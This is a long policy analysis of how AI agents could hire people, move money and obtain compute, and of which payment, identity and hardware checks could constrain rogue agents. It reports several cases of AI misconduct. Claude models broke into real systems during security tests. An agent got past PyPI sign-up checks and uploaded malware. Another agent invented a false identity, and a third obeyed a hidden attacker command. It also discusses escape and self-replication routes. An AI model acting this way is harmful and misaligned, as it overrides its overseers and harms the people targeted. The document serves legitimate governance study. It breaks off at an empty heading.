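In early December 2026 RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles, but it has never had nearly enough work for that many people. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, found 303 public tasks on February 20, when the site claimed 539,000 registered workers. The tasks had places for up to 12,049 people, and clients had filled fewer than 3% of those places. Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* repeats the founder's claim of $20,000 in monthly revenue from 500,000 users in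 the first two weeks, which is about four cents per user.

Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered himself for $5 an hour on a site where AI agents hire people and earned nothing in two days. No agent contacted him, so he applied for jobs himself. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents* describes an offer of $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic on behalf of an AI startup. When he hesitated, the agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours. His last job, putting up Valentine's Day flyers, turned out to be advertising for another AI company. Wilkins reports in *Boss Moves* that Rogers called the site "an extension of the circular AI hype machine."

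Some people have been paid. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé 2026) describes someone who earned $70 for standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that said an AI had hired them, though the client was a Hungarian artist trying out the site. Someone in Porto earned €9 for walking in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and filming it. The worker took the job even though the listing gave no reason for it.

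Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings. The best count, in YeckehZaare's *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026), is consistent with this. YeckehZaare collected 779 tasks on May 31, all but one from RentAHuman. The client was labeled as human on 676 tasks and as an agent or bot on 72. Those 72 tasks came from only 20 display names. Two rival sites were almost empty.

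The shortage of jobs on RentAHuman would help an outsider, even though it makes the site look like a failure. In February the median task drew 29 applications, so a client could lose most of the applicants and still have someone to hire. Some clients may not even have to pay. A researcher on the February study applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid. Of the 37 tasks that clients had closed as "completed", 35 had no record of a worker being hired.

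### What the 303 tasks asked for

The site gave every client an identifier that showed how the client had connected. Of the 303 tasks, 204 came through the ordinary website. The other 99 (32.7%) came through two programming channels, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP.

Mehta and Deshkumar each read all 303 tasks separately, compared their judgments and sorted the abusive tasks into six classes.

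| Class of abuse | Tasks | Median pay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening email accounts for the client |
| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Posing as a software engineer in interviews and daily meetings |
| Reconnaissance | 12 | $10 | Taking photos that record their exact location |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account |
| Getting past login checks | 1 | $60 | Helping with one-time passcodes |
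| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through the client's link |

Median pay in the study was $25 per worker across all tasks except two joke offers of about $1 million. The median was lower in four of the six classes of abuse. The impersonation jobs resemble those that North Korea's remote workers pay Americans and freelancers to do.

Some of the classifications seem harsh. Seven of the reconnaissance tasks were to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. The tasks marked as security-relevant also included a request to bring someone a cold soft drink in Barcelona. But another task was to track down a named person in San Francisco and approach them face to face.

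The researchers then wrote seven screening rules. One flagged requests to create accounts, another flagged clients who wanted to talk on WhatsApp or Telegram instead of the site, and another flagged low-paid tasks with many places. Together the rules flagged 52 of the 303 tasks (17.2%), with one false positive. They would probably do worse in practice, because the researchers had already read the tasks when they wrote the rules, and a fraudster can reword a listing. The rules caught 51 tasks that the researchers considered abusive, but the six classes contain only 35, and the study does not explain the difference.

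Even so, the rules show that the site missed easy cases. Some clients openly asked for as many as 100 new accounts with a shared password, and their listings stayed up. Several of the abusive tasks carried the site's "certified" badge.

### Workers could not tell who was hiring them

Workers who objected to working for an AI would have had trouble avoiding it. The site labeled the client as human on 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 from the programming channels. Client names were no more reliable, since one account that connected through MCP posted as "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor".

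By May at least some tasks carried an agent or bot label, so labeling may have improved. But either the client or the site chooses the label, and YeckehZaare found nothing in the public data that could confirm the labels. By contrast, 241 of the 779 tasks required workers to prove their identity.

Use of the programming channels does not show whether the client was a person or an agent either. Anyone who can write a short script can use an API key, and an agent's owner may approve each task before it goes out through MCP. The busiest MCP account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds. That is too fast for a person to type each one, but a person could have written all 20 in advance and had a program upload them. The count can also miss agents, because an agent that operates a browser looks like an ordinary visitor to the website. The 32.7% is therefore a minimum for automated posting,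 and we can infer very little from it about how many agents were acting on their own.

Mehta and Deshkumar found direct evidence of people using automation to commit fraud, but only suggestive evidence of agents doing things their owners had not approved. For example, an account called "Cursor Agent", apparently a coding assistant, posted seven software and design jobs, but it is unclear whether its owner knew. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a 2026 survey of AI agents, calls for studies of other sites and later periods before anyone generalizes from these results.

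A request for 100 email accounts is suspicious whoever posts it, so a screening rule can flag it without establishing who is to blame, which a court would need to know.

### Krook's proposals

Stalking, like the terrorist attack described earlier, can be split into errands that each look harmless. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, describes a hypothetical stalker who uses an agent to learn someone's daily routine. One worker notes when a person leaves a building in the morning, a second photographs another address in the afternoon, and a third checks which car is parked outside a house at night, but only the agent and the stalker see all three reports.

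In that case the stalker is guilty, although the police would still have to find him. Krook is more worried about cases in which nobody is guilty. He imagines a user who tells an agent to make lots of money. The agent sets up a pyramid scheme by hiring people on Fiverr, a freelance site, to register a company and organize meetings. The user did not intend a crime, the developer did not foresee it, the workers may not have known about it, and the agent is not a legal person. Krook's evidence that agents can go this far beyond their instructions includes an Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency during training, although its task did not call for it.

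Krook works through five scenarios with four parties in each, and finds someone clearly guilty in only one of the 20 combinations. In nine, the party is not liable at all. That count overstates the problem, because five of the nine are the AI agents, which no court could convict anyway. Krook also notes that if the user hides behind a false identity, a worker may be the only person the police can find, which gives the police a strong reason to stretch the charges to cover the worker.

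To close the gap, Krook would make users liable for their agents, roughly as Britain's Animals Act 1971 makes keepers liable for dangerous animals. A keeper who knows that an animal is dangerous can be liable for what it does, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. Krook also considers making it a crime to bypass a model's safeguards. He raises objections to both ideas. An agent may misbehave so rarely that its owner has no reason to think it dangerous, and researchers bypass safeguards to find weaknesses in them.

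Krook expects workers will come to owe a duty of care, so that someone who accepts a huge unexplained money transfer from an AI agent would be negligent. A duty to question suspicious jobs is reasonable. His call for strict liability is harder to justify, because it would make workers liable even if they suspected nothing.

Krook would apply to developers the Australian legal idea that a company's systems and policies can show its state of mind, so prosecutors would not need to find one guilty manager. He would also hold developers strictly liable for harm to society, as the law does with some chemical manufacturers. Developers could reply that they cannot prevent every misuse, and Krook concedes that people still find ways around the safeguards despite years of research. A fine for unavoidable failures would work more like a tax on releasing models, though it would still give companies a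 reason to test them longer.

He rejects punishing the agent. If a court banned one copy, the user could open a new chat and start again.

Making users liable seems the most practical of these proposals, because a user chose to give the agent a bank card. According to Clubic, RentAHuman's terms already make the client responsible for what the agent does and for paying the people it hires. But if an agent has escaped its owner and uses a stolen account, there is no client for the worker to sue.

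### Who could turn the job down?

The worker can refuse a task, but usually sees only that task and competes with many other people for it. Suppose a task looks odd enough to put off nine in ten applicants. With 29 applicants, the chance that all of them drop out is 0.9^29, or about 5%, so the client finds somebody about 95% of the time.

RentAHuman can see and compare all the tasks a client posts, and it can turn people away. When the lawyer who wrote the JURIST commentary tried to sign up from Iran, mostly out of curiosity, the platform replied that its tasks were not available there. Yet requests for fake accounts had stayed online in February.

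Platforms have generally put responsibility on their users. Taskrabbit's *Global Terms of Service* disclaim liability for what clients and workers agree between themselves. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Acceptable Use Policy*, written for an older marketplace of small online tasks, banned illegal and fraudulent uses and made users responsible for any automation tools they ran. These rules let a platform expel clients it catches breaking them but don't require it to look for violations.

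Mehta and Deshkumar want platforms to label agents accurately, limit how fast an account can post, require a person to approve risky tasks, and stop clients from canceling payment once people have applied. These measures are inexpensive and would catch careless fraudsters, but the stalker's three errands would probably get through. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that a filter has to judge combinations of harmless-looking steps, which is hard if the client posts each step from a different account.

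Employment law might eventually give platforms a stronger reason to know their clients. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber drivers were entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber controlled their work so closely. JURIST argues that the case for employment is even stronger when an AI agent gives workers very exact instructions. If a court agreed, it would have to identify a person or company as the employer.

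Even if RentAHuman had strict rules, an agent could hire people elsewhere. The two rival sites that YeckehZaare checked were almost empty, but an agent can pose as a human client on TaskRabbit or Fiverr, much as GPT-4 did in 2023. Card companies and Stripe can refuse to process payments on any of these sites, though they see little of what the payments are for.

The company that runs the AI model may be in the best position to intervene, because it can see the original instruction and the plan for dividing up the work. It can train the model to refuse, or make it ask its user before hiring anyone. Refusals do hinder agents. In later tests, ARC Evals stopped helping agents that got stuck, but it still had to step in when a model refused a task.

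The developer loses this view when someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computer. Krook adds that if agents built on Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek each handled part of the same crime, no developer would see the whole plan.

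## Payment and identity checks against AI agents, 2025 to 2026

A payment company may see what an AI agent buys even when the model's developer cannot see what the agent is doing. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a 2025 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Peter Denton proposed using the payment system to control agents. Denton works on payments at the Bank, but the proposal is his own and not Bank policy.

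### Denton's proposal

Many proposals for regulating AI focus on training, especially the chips it requires. Denton thinks what people let a finished model use will matter about as much. With money, an agent could hire people, advertise, or rent processors and copy itself onto them.

Denton considers payments a good place to intervene because they can be measured and most pass through a few large banks, card networks and messaging systems. The law already requires these firms to watch for certain payments and block them. Denton applies Farrell and Newman's theory of chokepoints to agents and suggests that cutting off an agent's money could work as a "kill switch". Unlike a ban on a technology, it would also be easy to reverse if the fears turned out to be exaggerated.

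He lists five possible tools:

- compulsory registration of any wallet (an account or store of digital money) that an agent controls
- tighter management of the programming interfaces through which agents reach financial services
- limits on what an agent's wallet can buy, or on how much and how often it can pay
- flags on unusual payments, which would go to someone for review
- powers, prepared in advance, to deny agents service in an emergency

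Suppose a travel agency registers a wallet for its AI booking agent, with a limit of $2,000 a day and permission to pay only airlines and hotels. If the agent tries to spend $1,900 on rented processors, the payment fails even though it is under the daily limit.

People would keep their present freedom to spend, while agents would use a second, more restricted tier. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe a similar choice between walling off the agent economy from the human one and leaving it "permeable". They expect it to be highly permeable if nobody plans otherwise.

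The two tiers work only if banks can tell which customers are agents. Denton mentions a *Washington Post* journalist whose shopping agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking him. To a bank, the purchase probably looked like one he had made himself.

### Does an agent need money?

Denton claims that AI systems without financial access "cannot act at a meaningful scale", at least in today's economy. The hacking incidents of 2026 are evidence against the broadest version of this claim, because an agent can break into a computer without buying anything, so a bank may have nothing to block. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own security tests. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, says that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations.

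But in these cases the AI companies were paying for the hardware. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, points out in Hyperdimensional's *On the loose* that large models, unlike most software, cost a lot to run. An agent that left its company would have to find processors and keep paying for them. Ball expects some of these agents to take odd jobs online, where competition among them would push pay down until it barely covered their running costs. He thinks many would then turn to crime.

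If one copy of an agent needs hardware that rents for $20 an hour, it has to pay $14,400 a month. A hundred copies need $1.44 million a month, which is hard to earn or move without using many accounts. Denton's claim is therefore much stronger for an agent that has to support itself. But such an agent might steal computing time instead of renting it, which payment controls would not stop.

### What happened when agents met the checks

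*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models had the separate skills they would need to copy themselves across the internet. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds of task.

Every model failed the task of passing a simple KYC check with a made-up identity. The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a summary of the same research, concludes that the models would have had serious trouble getting into the ordinary financial system "without human enablers". It also predicts that better image generation would soon raise scores on this task substantially.

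A model that succeeds on 7% of attempts has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If the checker locks it out after two failures, that chance falls to about 14%. Banks can therefore greatly reduce an agent's chance of success by limiting repeated attempts, provided that the agent cannot start again at another bank.

The 60% success rate that the AI Security Institute later reported for 2025 combines results from 11 of the 20 tests, so we can't infer from it whether any model could pass the KYC check. Models and image generators have since improved so much that the 2025 failures are weak evidence of what agents can do now.

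Agents have also done badly when asked to earn money. Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive* describes two runs in which another AI model simulated the internet. Each agent had to make money "by any means necessary" or be shut down. Neither earned anything. The first refused to cheat and ended by writing that it would "rather die honest at 418 tokens than rich by breaking verification systems". Tokens are the units of text a model processes, and the agent was running out of its allowance. The second invented a name, birth date and address when asked for its identity on a job site.

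Both agents concluded early on that the world was simulated, which may have affected their behavior. Two runs are also too few to show how often an agent would lie. In a real trial, an agent called Cass got access to a credit card, sent a lot of spam and leaked passwords, but made no sales, according to Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Credit Card Access, Immediately Leaks Passwords, Fails Spectacularly*. CAPTCHAs also hindered it.

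A more capable model, Claude Mythos 5, got further in an incident during Anthropic's security tests. TechRadar's *Anthropic reveals rogue AI agents hate CAPTCHAs, just like you* describes how it tried to open an account on PyPI, a public store of software packages. The sign-up checks delayed it for a long time, but such a delay helps only if someone uses it to intervene. The model eventually got through and uploaded malware, which 15 entities downloaded.

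According to Claw Times, citing CoinDesk, ClawBank announced that its AI agent Manfred had formed an American company, obtained a tax number and opened an insured bank account without human intervention. ClawBank sells financial tools for agents, so it had a reason to exaggerate. American banks generally have to identify a person who controls a company before opening its account, so the application presumably named someone.

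### Know your agent

"Know your agent" schemes would extend know-your-customer checks to AI agents, establishing whom an agent works for and what that person allows it to do. *Agents are starting to operate real systems*, published by the investment firm a16z crypto, describes a digital credential that links an agent to its principal, its permissions and its reputation. The issuer signs the credential cryptographically, so anyone can check who issued it and whether someone has altered it.

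Suppose a dentist wants an agent to order supplies. A card company gives the agent a permanent number, records the dentist as the responsible person, and limits the agent to $500 a week at three suppliers. When the agent orders $300 of gloves, the supplier's computer checks the signature, the limit, and whether the card company has revoked the credential. Both sides keep a record. If the agent starts ordering laptops instead, the orders fail and the dentist can have the credential revoked.

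The records get complicated when an agent relies on other services. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, notes that an agent may use one company's model, another's data and a third's wallet, and may hire further agents. An investigator would have to determine whether each important step stayed within what the principal had authorized.

Spending limits would be useful even if no agent ever went rogue. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip someone $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000. Another agent, AIxbt, sent $100,000 in cryptocurrency to an attacker who had secretly given it a command. A daily limit of $1,000 would have kept each agent's loss that day to at most $1,000.

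Businesses have commercial reasons to adopt these schemes. Mastercard already issues credentials to registered agents so that shops can tell them from malicious bots, according to Tech Times' *AI Agents Can Buy, Hire, and Pay Other Agents* (2026). Many shops would otherwise turn all agents away. Daodu (2026) reports in *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* that Amazon and JPMorgan are blocking agents that have the means to pay. But in May 2026 Amazon's cloud division launched a service that lets agents make payments.

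But these schemes mainly let welcome agents in. A shop that wants more sales has little reason to investigate an agent that pays promptly and causes the shop no trouble, even if the agent is using the purchases to harm someone else.

### Compulsory registration

A voluntary credential also does nothing about an agent whose owner never applies for one. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a new kind of legal entity, the "A-corp", which AIs would run and identifiable people would own. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Each of its official acts would need a digital certificate to have legal effect. They do not think voluntary adoption would be enough.

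They want to connect an agent's actions to a person and to tell agents apart. Telling agents apart is harder than it sounds. In their example, someone asks an agent to speed up the home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the network has been using a defense contractor's connection. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and none of the rest accepts responsibility.

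Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to solve this through self-interest. Each would own the money and processors that the AIs running it need for their goals, so those AIs would be careful about whom they gave access to. Fines would also hinder their goals, so they should avoid acts that lead to them. This applies Becker's theory of crime to AIs. It may work for an agent that expects to be in business next year, but an agent that is about to be shut down, or that expects to gain far more than the company owns, has much less to lose.

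Ball also wants every agent to have a permanent identifier, but he would give one even to agents that no person owns. Those that obeyed the law could trade, while authorities could blacklist criminal ones and freeze their assets. He opposes a complete ban because an agent shut out of lawful work would have only crime left. The risk is that a well-behaved agent can save money and gain influence. The East India Company traded in Bengal with official permission for about a century before it took over the province.

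With any register, an unregistered agent can pretend to be a person, so Ball would give human users identifiers as well. He wants to protect anonymous speech, perhaps by letting people prove that they are human without saying who they are, but he would not allow anonymous accounts with access to large amounts of cloud computing. He doubts that the US government could build such a system competently or that Americans would trust it.

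### Where stablecoins can be stopped

Agents can pay without a bank account by using stablecoins, which are usually tied to the dollar. Under x402, the most widely used standard for this, payment is part of an ordinary web request. A program requests data from a website, the site replies with a price, and the program pays and receives the data.

Payments attributed to AI agents are small in total, and estimates depend on what analysts count. Tech Times reports about $50 million in 165 million transactions by late April 2026, or around 30 cents each. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge 2026) counted $52.7 million by September but concluded that agents were not responsible for most of it. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives an adjusted total of about $15 million since May 2025. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares figures for a single 30-day period. The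 reported volume was $24 million, but blockchain records showed $3 million, and $1.6 million remained after an analyst removed apparent self-trades.

Even the $50 million is a sixteenth of what North Korea's remote workers reportedly earn in a year. Strict controls on x402 would therefore inconvenience few people today but would also stop very little.

Authorities still have some control over stablecoins. Issuers can freeze tokens at a particular address and sometimes confiscate them. Exchanges that convert tokens into bank money can demand identification, as can companies that hold customers' wallets. Denton thinks these controls are enough for now because employers and suppliers mostly use ordinary money. He also expects decentralized systems to develop chokepoints as they grow. One stablecoin, Tether's USDT, already makes up about 60% of the market.

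Marino and Juels are less confident. Before an issuer can freeze an agent's funds, someone has to link an address to the agent, and addresses do not include names. Some exchanges and issuers check their customers poorly or operate where few rules apply. As more sellers accept stablecoins directly, agents will have less need to convert them. Criminals still launder money through stablecoins despite the issuers' powers to freeze them.

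A freeze also does less damage to an agent that spends its money quickly. If an agent earns $1,000 a day and spends it all by evening, freezing its wallet costs it at most a day's income. The freeze does more damage only if the issuer recognizes the agent's next wallet or sellers refuse to serve the agent.

Bitcoin and similar cryptocurrencies are harder to control than stablecoins because they have no issuer that could freeze them. Marino and Juels also worry about smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and pay out money automatically. Usually nobody can change one once it is running. They imagine an agent that is told to increase its holdings and launches a pyramid scheme, which keeps taking people's money after the authorities discover it. If the scheme collects stablecoins, the issuer might still freeze them.

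Gong expects agents to start in this unregulated part of finance because a program can use a wallet there immediately. To become a bank's customer, it would need a legal owner, an account and a decision about who pays if something goes wrong.

### Borrowed accounts

An agent that cannot pass an identity check can look for a person who has passed one. Black and colleagues thought human help might be enough to fill the gaps in the models' skills. The hosts of North Korea's remote workers gave this kind of help, and their bank accounts were real and in real names. A know-your-agent credential has the same weakness, because its lawful holder can let another agent use it.

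Spending limits can make borrowed accounts much less useful. For example, an agent that needs $60,000 a month needs only one helper if that person's account can handle the full amount. If banks limit each account operated by software to $2,000 a month, the agent needs 30 helpers. If each helper has a 5% chance each month of quitting or being caught, the chance that all 30 last the month is about 21%, and the agent has to recruit one or two replacements a month on average. Each person it approaches might report it.

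Payment and identity checks work against an agent whose helpers have ordinary accounts and want to be paid. But Ball says he has met people, some with considerable resources, who intend to release self-sufficient agents deliberately. A rich sympathizer could register a company, pass every check and give the agent a large budget. Investigators could then use the register to identify whom to question, if they learned of the harm in time.

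A helper might not know what the agent is doing. Someone who lends an account to what looks like a harmless trading program is like a money mule whose employer seems legitimate. Stricter rules could hold account holders liable for whatever the agent does, which would encourage people to be careful about lending their accounts but would also make it risky to use an honest agent that might make a mistake.

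### What the checks cost everyone else

Even a good flagging system would mostly flag lawful users. If 100 of a million registered agents were rogue, a system that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would produce 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Reviewers could look first at the agents that spend the most, but somebody would still have to decide whether to hold each payment while the agent's owner waited.

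Asking people to approve every purchase would defeat much of the purpose of having an agent. In an experiment at Anthropic, reported by Tech Times, agents representing 69 employees made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. Approving those deals at two minutes each would have taken about six hours. By Visa's figures, the average x402 payment is around 14 cents, less than the value of a minute of almost anyone's time.

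A detailed log of what an agent searched for, whom it contacted and what it bought could also reveal its owner's illnesses or politics. Such records don't necessarily help the owner get money back. According to Tech Times, American law does not yet protect shoppers when an agent's purchase goes wrong.

Denton's emergency power would be easiest to use now, while agents buy little. If hospitals and food distributors come to rely on agents for ordering, cutting off every agent's payments would leave those organizations short of supplies. A government would then want to block only the dangerous agents, and it would need to have kept track of which ones they were.

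## Control of computing hardware, 2022 to 2026

An AI agent that gets around payment checks still has to run on a physical machine. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that advanced AI runs on, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of them. Millions of Americans could host a laptop for a North Korean programmer, but hardly any other company could make a chip that TSMC refused to make.

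Large numbers of these machines are also hard to hide. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so a thousand of them need about 10 megawatts, plus power for cooling. The local electricity company would know about a customer of that size. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments use chip factories, distributors and cloud companies as chokepoints, so that they could pause the training of dangerous models. Its proposals include a worldwide register of chips.

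However, hardware controls work much better against someone who needs a thousand servers than against someone who needs one, because a single server fits in an office.

### Who could refuse

An outsider that wants computing power could buy chips or servers from a reseller, or rent time on a cloud provider's servers. It could also use a machine that someone else has already installed, such as a university server, if the operator allows it or fails to notice.

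A reseller has only one chance to refuse a sale, because it cannot take back a chip that has left the country. A cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time and already records each customer's usage for billing. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, considered this the main advantage of controlling rentals instead of relying on export bans alone. The operator of an installed machine can switch it off, but must first know that something is wrong.

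### Customer checks for rented compute

Egan and Heim proposed that the US government adapt banks' know-your-customer rules for cloud providers. Providers would identify customers who used very large amounts of compute, report those who matched a high-risk profile, and refuse service to those the government named. The threshold would be a number of computing operations, which a provider can work out from the chip-hours on a customer's bill without looking at the customer's data.

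They were mainly worried about organizations training powerful new models, including Chinese companies that could rent chips they were not allowed to import. In a footnote, they added that providers should make sure each customer is a legitimate legal entity, so that a rogue AI could not rent hardware to copy itself. But another footnote excluded compute for running finished models from their proposal, and a rogue AI copying itself would mostly need that kind.

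The US government proposed a rule of this type in January 2024. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) would have required American cloud providers to collect a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and internet addresses. Providers would also have had to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of the customer, and make their foreign resellers run the same checks.

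The rule exempted accounts whose holders and owners were all American. Providers had to make a reasonable effort to confirm this, but a rogue AI could have rented servers in the real name of a willing American helper, much as North Korean workers use their hosts' addresses.

*Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) predicted a final rule on verifying cloud customers by the end of that year, but in 2026 the rule was still only a proposal. That spring, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, wrote in *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (Issues in Science and Technology) that cloud providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers. The House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use of chips, but the Senate had not.

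### Training a model and running copies of it

Training a large model takes far more hardware than running it. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 operations as one possible ceiling for a training run. If an eight-chip server performs 3 × 10^15 useful operations a second, reaching that ceiling takes

10^25 / (3 × 10^15) ≈ 3.3 × 10^9 seconds

or about 105 years. A company that wants to finish in 40 days therefore needs nearly a thousand servers, and a provider can hardly overlook an order like that.

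Running a trained model mainly requires enough memory to hold it. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers set during training) at half a byte each needs 500 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, so the model fits on one server with some memory left for computation. A model with ten trillion parameters at one byte each needs 16 of these servers just to hold it, and perhaps 20 in practice. Either model could run on this hardware for years without reaching a threshold of 10^25 operations.

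Al Ramiah and colleagues also warn that fixed thresholds go out of date, because better training methods let developers build an equally capable model with less compute. They suggest that experts regularly lower the limit. That would help regulate training, but a limit low enough to cover a single server would also apply to thousands of ordinary businesses and university laboratories.

Cloud providers could instead look for suspicious patterns of use. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives the example of a customer who uses an exceptional amount of compute to search for weaknesses in software, but says such a customer might not stand out. Looking at what the customer's model is doing would be more informative but much more intrusive. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes the privacy problem as worse for running models than for training them, because a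 provider would have to monitor people's individual requests.

### How smugglers got the chips out

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it tightened the rules and extended license requirements to more countries, partly to stop traders from sending chips to China through them, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. These controls are the best available test of hardware as a chokepoint. The outsiders here are Chinese companies, which have far more money and legal standing than a rogue AI would, but also want far more chips.

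By December 2026, American prosecutors had brought five cases against 14 defendants, according to *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four of them.

| Seller | Value in the charges | How prosecutors say the goods got out |
|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Florida | $3.89 million in payments | Fake contracts, then through Malaysia and Thailand |
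| Hao Global, Texas | $160 million in chips | Labels such as "adapter modules" |
| Earthmade Computer, California | $300 million in servers | False destinations, then through Malaysia or Singapore |
| Three men linked to the server maker Supermicro | $510 million in servers | A Southeast Asian company that forwarded them |

Shell companies handled much of the smuggling. Janford Realtor had never completed a property deal, and a US attorney said that Hao Global had virtually no assets. Both companies existed, so a supplier that checked only for that would have found no problem. Many suppliers were presumably unwitting brokers. According to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*, Earthmade's owner, Greg Lui, gave American manufacturers false documents about where their servers were going.

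The Supermicro case shows how smugglers can defeat inspections. Prosecutors say that in August 2025 Supermicro's auditors counted 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises, but that these were nonworking dummies and the real ones had already gone to China. That December, just before a government inspection, a Taiwanese broker named Willy Sun and others allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers from one machine to another. Sun pleaded guilty to four charges in November 2026. The Supermicro co-founder Wally Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant is at large in Taiwan. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro.

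The penalty for smuggling is already severe, at up to 20 years in prison. The defendants presumably thought they were unlikely to be caught, which again fits Nagin's research.

### How many chips, and what could they run?

Dennis puts the total for the four cases at $974 million, but that figure mixes payments, chips and whole servers, and it leaves out smugglers who weren't caught. In a separate case, Taiwanese prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers with newer Nvidia chips reached China.

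Prosecutors say the Janford group exported 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips before agents stopped a later shipment. AI servers typically hold eight chips, so

400 / 8 = 50 servers

If these were the larger-memory version of the A100, each server could hold the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example. One small smuggling ring, operating under the name of an estate agency, would then have moved enough hardware to run about 50 copies of that model, or two copies of a model ten times the size. Each copy could work on many tasks at once.

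The division does not show that anyone ran 50 copies of anything, because the buyers may have spread the chips over different machines or used them for something else. Nor does it show that a rogue AI could have bought the chips, since it would have needed about $3.89 million and someone to unpack the boxes, install the chips and pay for electricity. The division also does not indicate the total number of smuggled chips.

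A similar calculation for Lui's business gives a larger number. He paid about $7.6 million for 27 H100 servers, or $281,000 each. At that price, $300 million buys almost 1,070 servers with more than 8,500 chips. A company would need roughly a thousand servers to reach 10^25 operations in 40 days, so these would be about enough if a single buyer got all of them and could connect them.

*Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025) reports an Nvidia spokesman's argument that smuggled chips are a poor basis for a data center because the company does not repair or support them. Nvidia has an interest in playing down smuggling, but the argument is reasonable for someone running thousands of chips, some of which will fail every week. The lack of repairs and support matters less to someone who needs 50 servers and can use the broken ones for parts.

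### From buying chips to renting them

Chinese companies could rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips after Nvidia* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. American companies provided some of this access. Shenzhen University, for example, used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. This became public only because Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents.

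For years the US government told companies that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It reversed this position on November 19, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to a foreign data center that gives companies from China or certain other countries access to a large amount of computing power. It also requires a license to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States.

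National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that the threshold for data centers equals 758 H100 chips, or 95 eight-chip servers. Sellers must now find out how a data center's operator screens its own customers, including who owns them. If the operator will not say, the government presumes that the seller knew about any forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt.

According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also requires a foreign operator to get a license before it starts renting a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company, even if it bought the chips lawfully years ago. This gives the United States, over exported chips, some of the control that Egan and Heim thought a government could have only over rented ones. Enforcing the rule abroad will be harder, though an operator that wants more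 American chips has a good reason to comply.

It is too early to say whether the rule works. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds* (2026) questions whether the bureau has the authority to issue it, since the bureau had asked Congress for a new law on remote access. The rule does not cover data centers inside the United States. It also does not cover renters with no link to the listed countries, which would include a rogue AI using an American company's name.

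The controls since 2022 pushed Chinese demand first to intermediaries and then to foreign data centers, and they probably made computing power more expensive. They did not stop Chinese companies from building advanced models. Singh reports a former OpenAI researcher's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. But smuggling and rental cannot explain all of China's progress. China also makes its own chips, and Washington has allowed limited sales of the H200, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in to its* (2026).

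### Checking where a chip is

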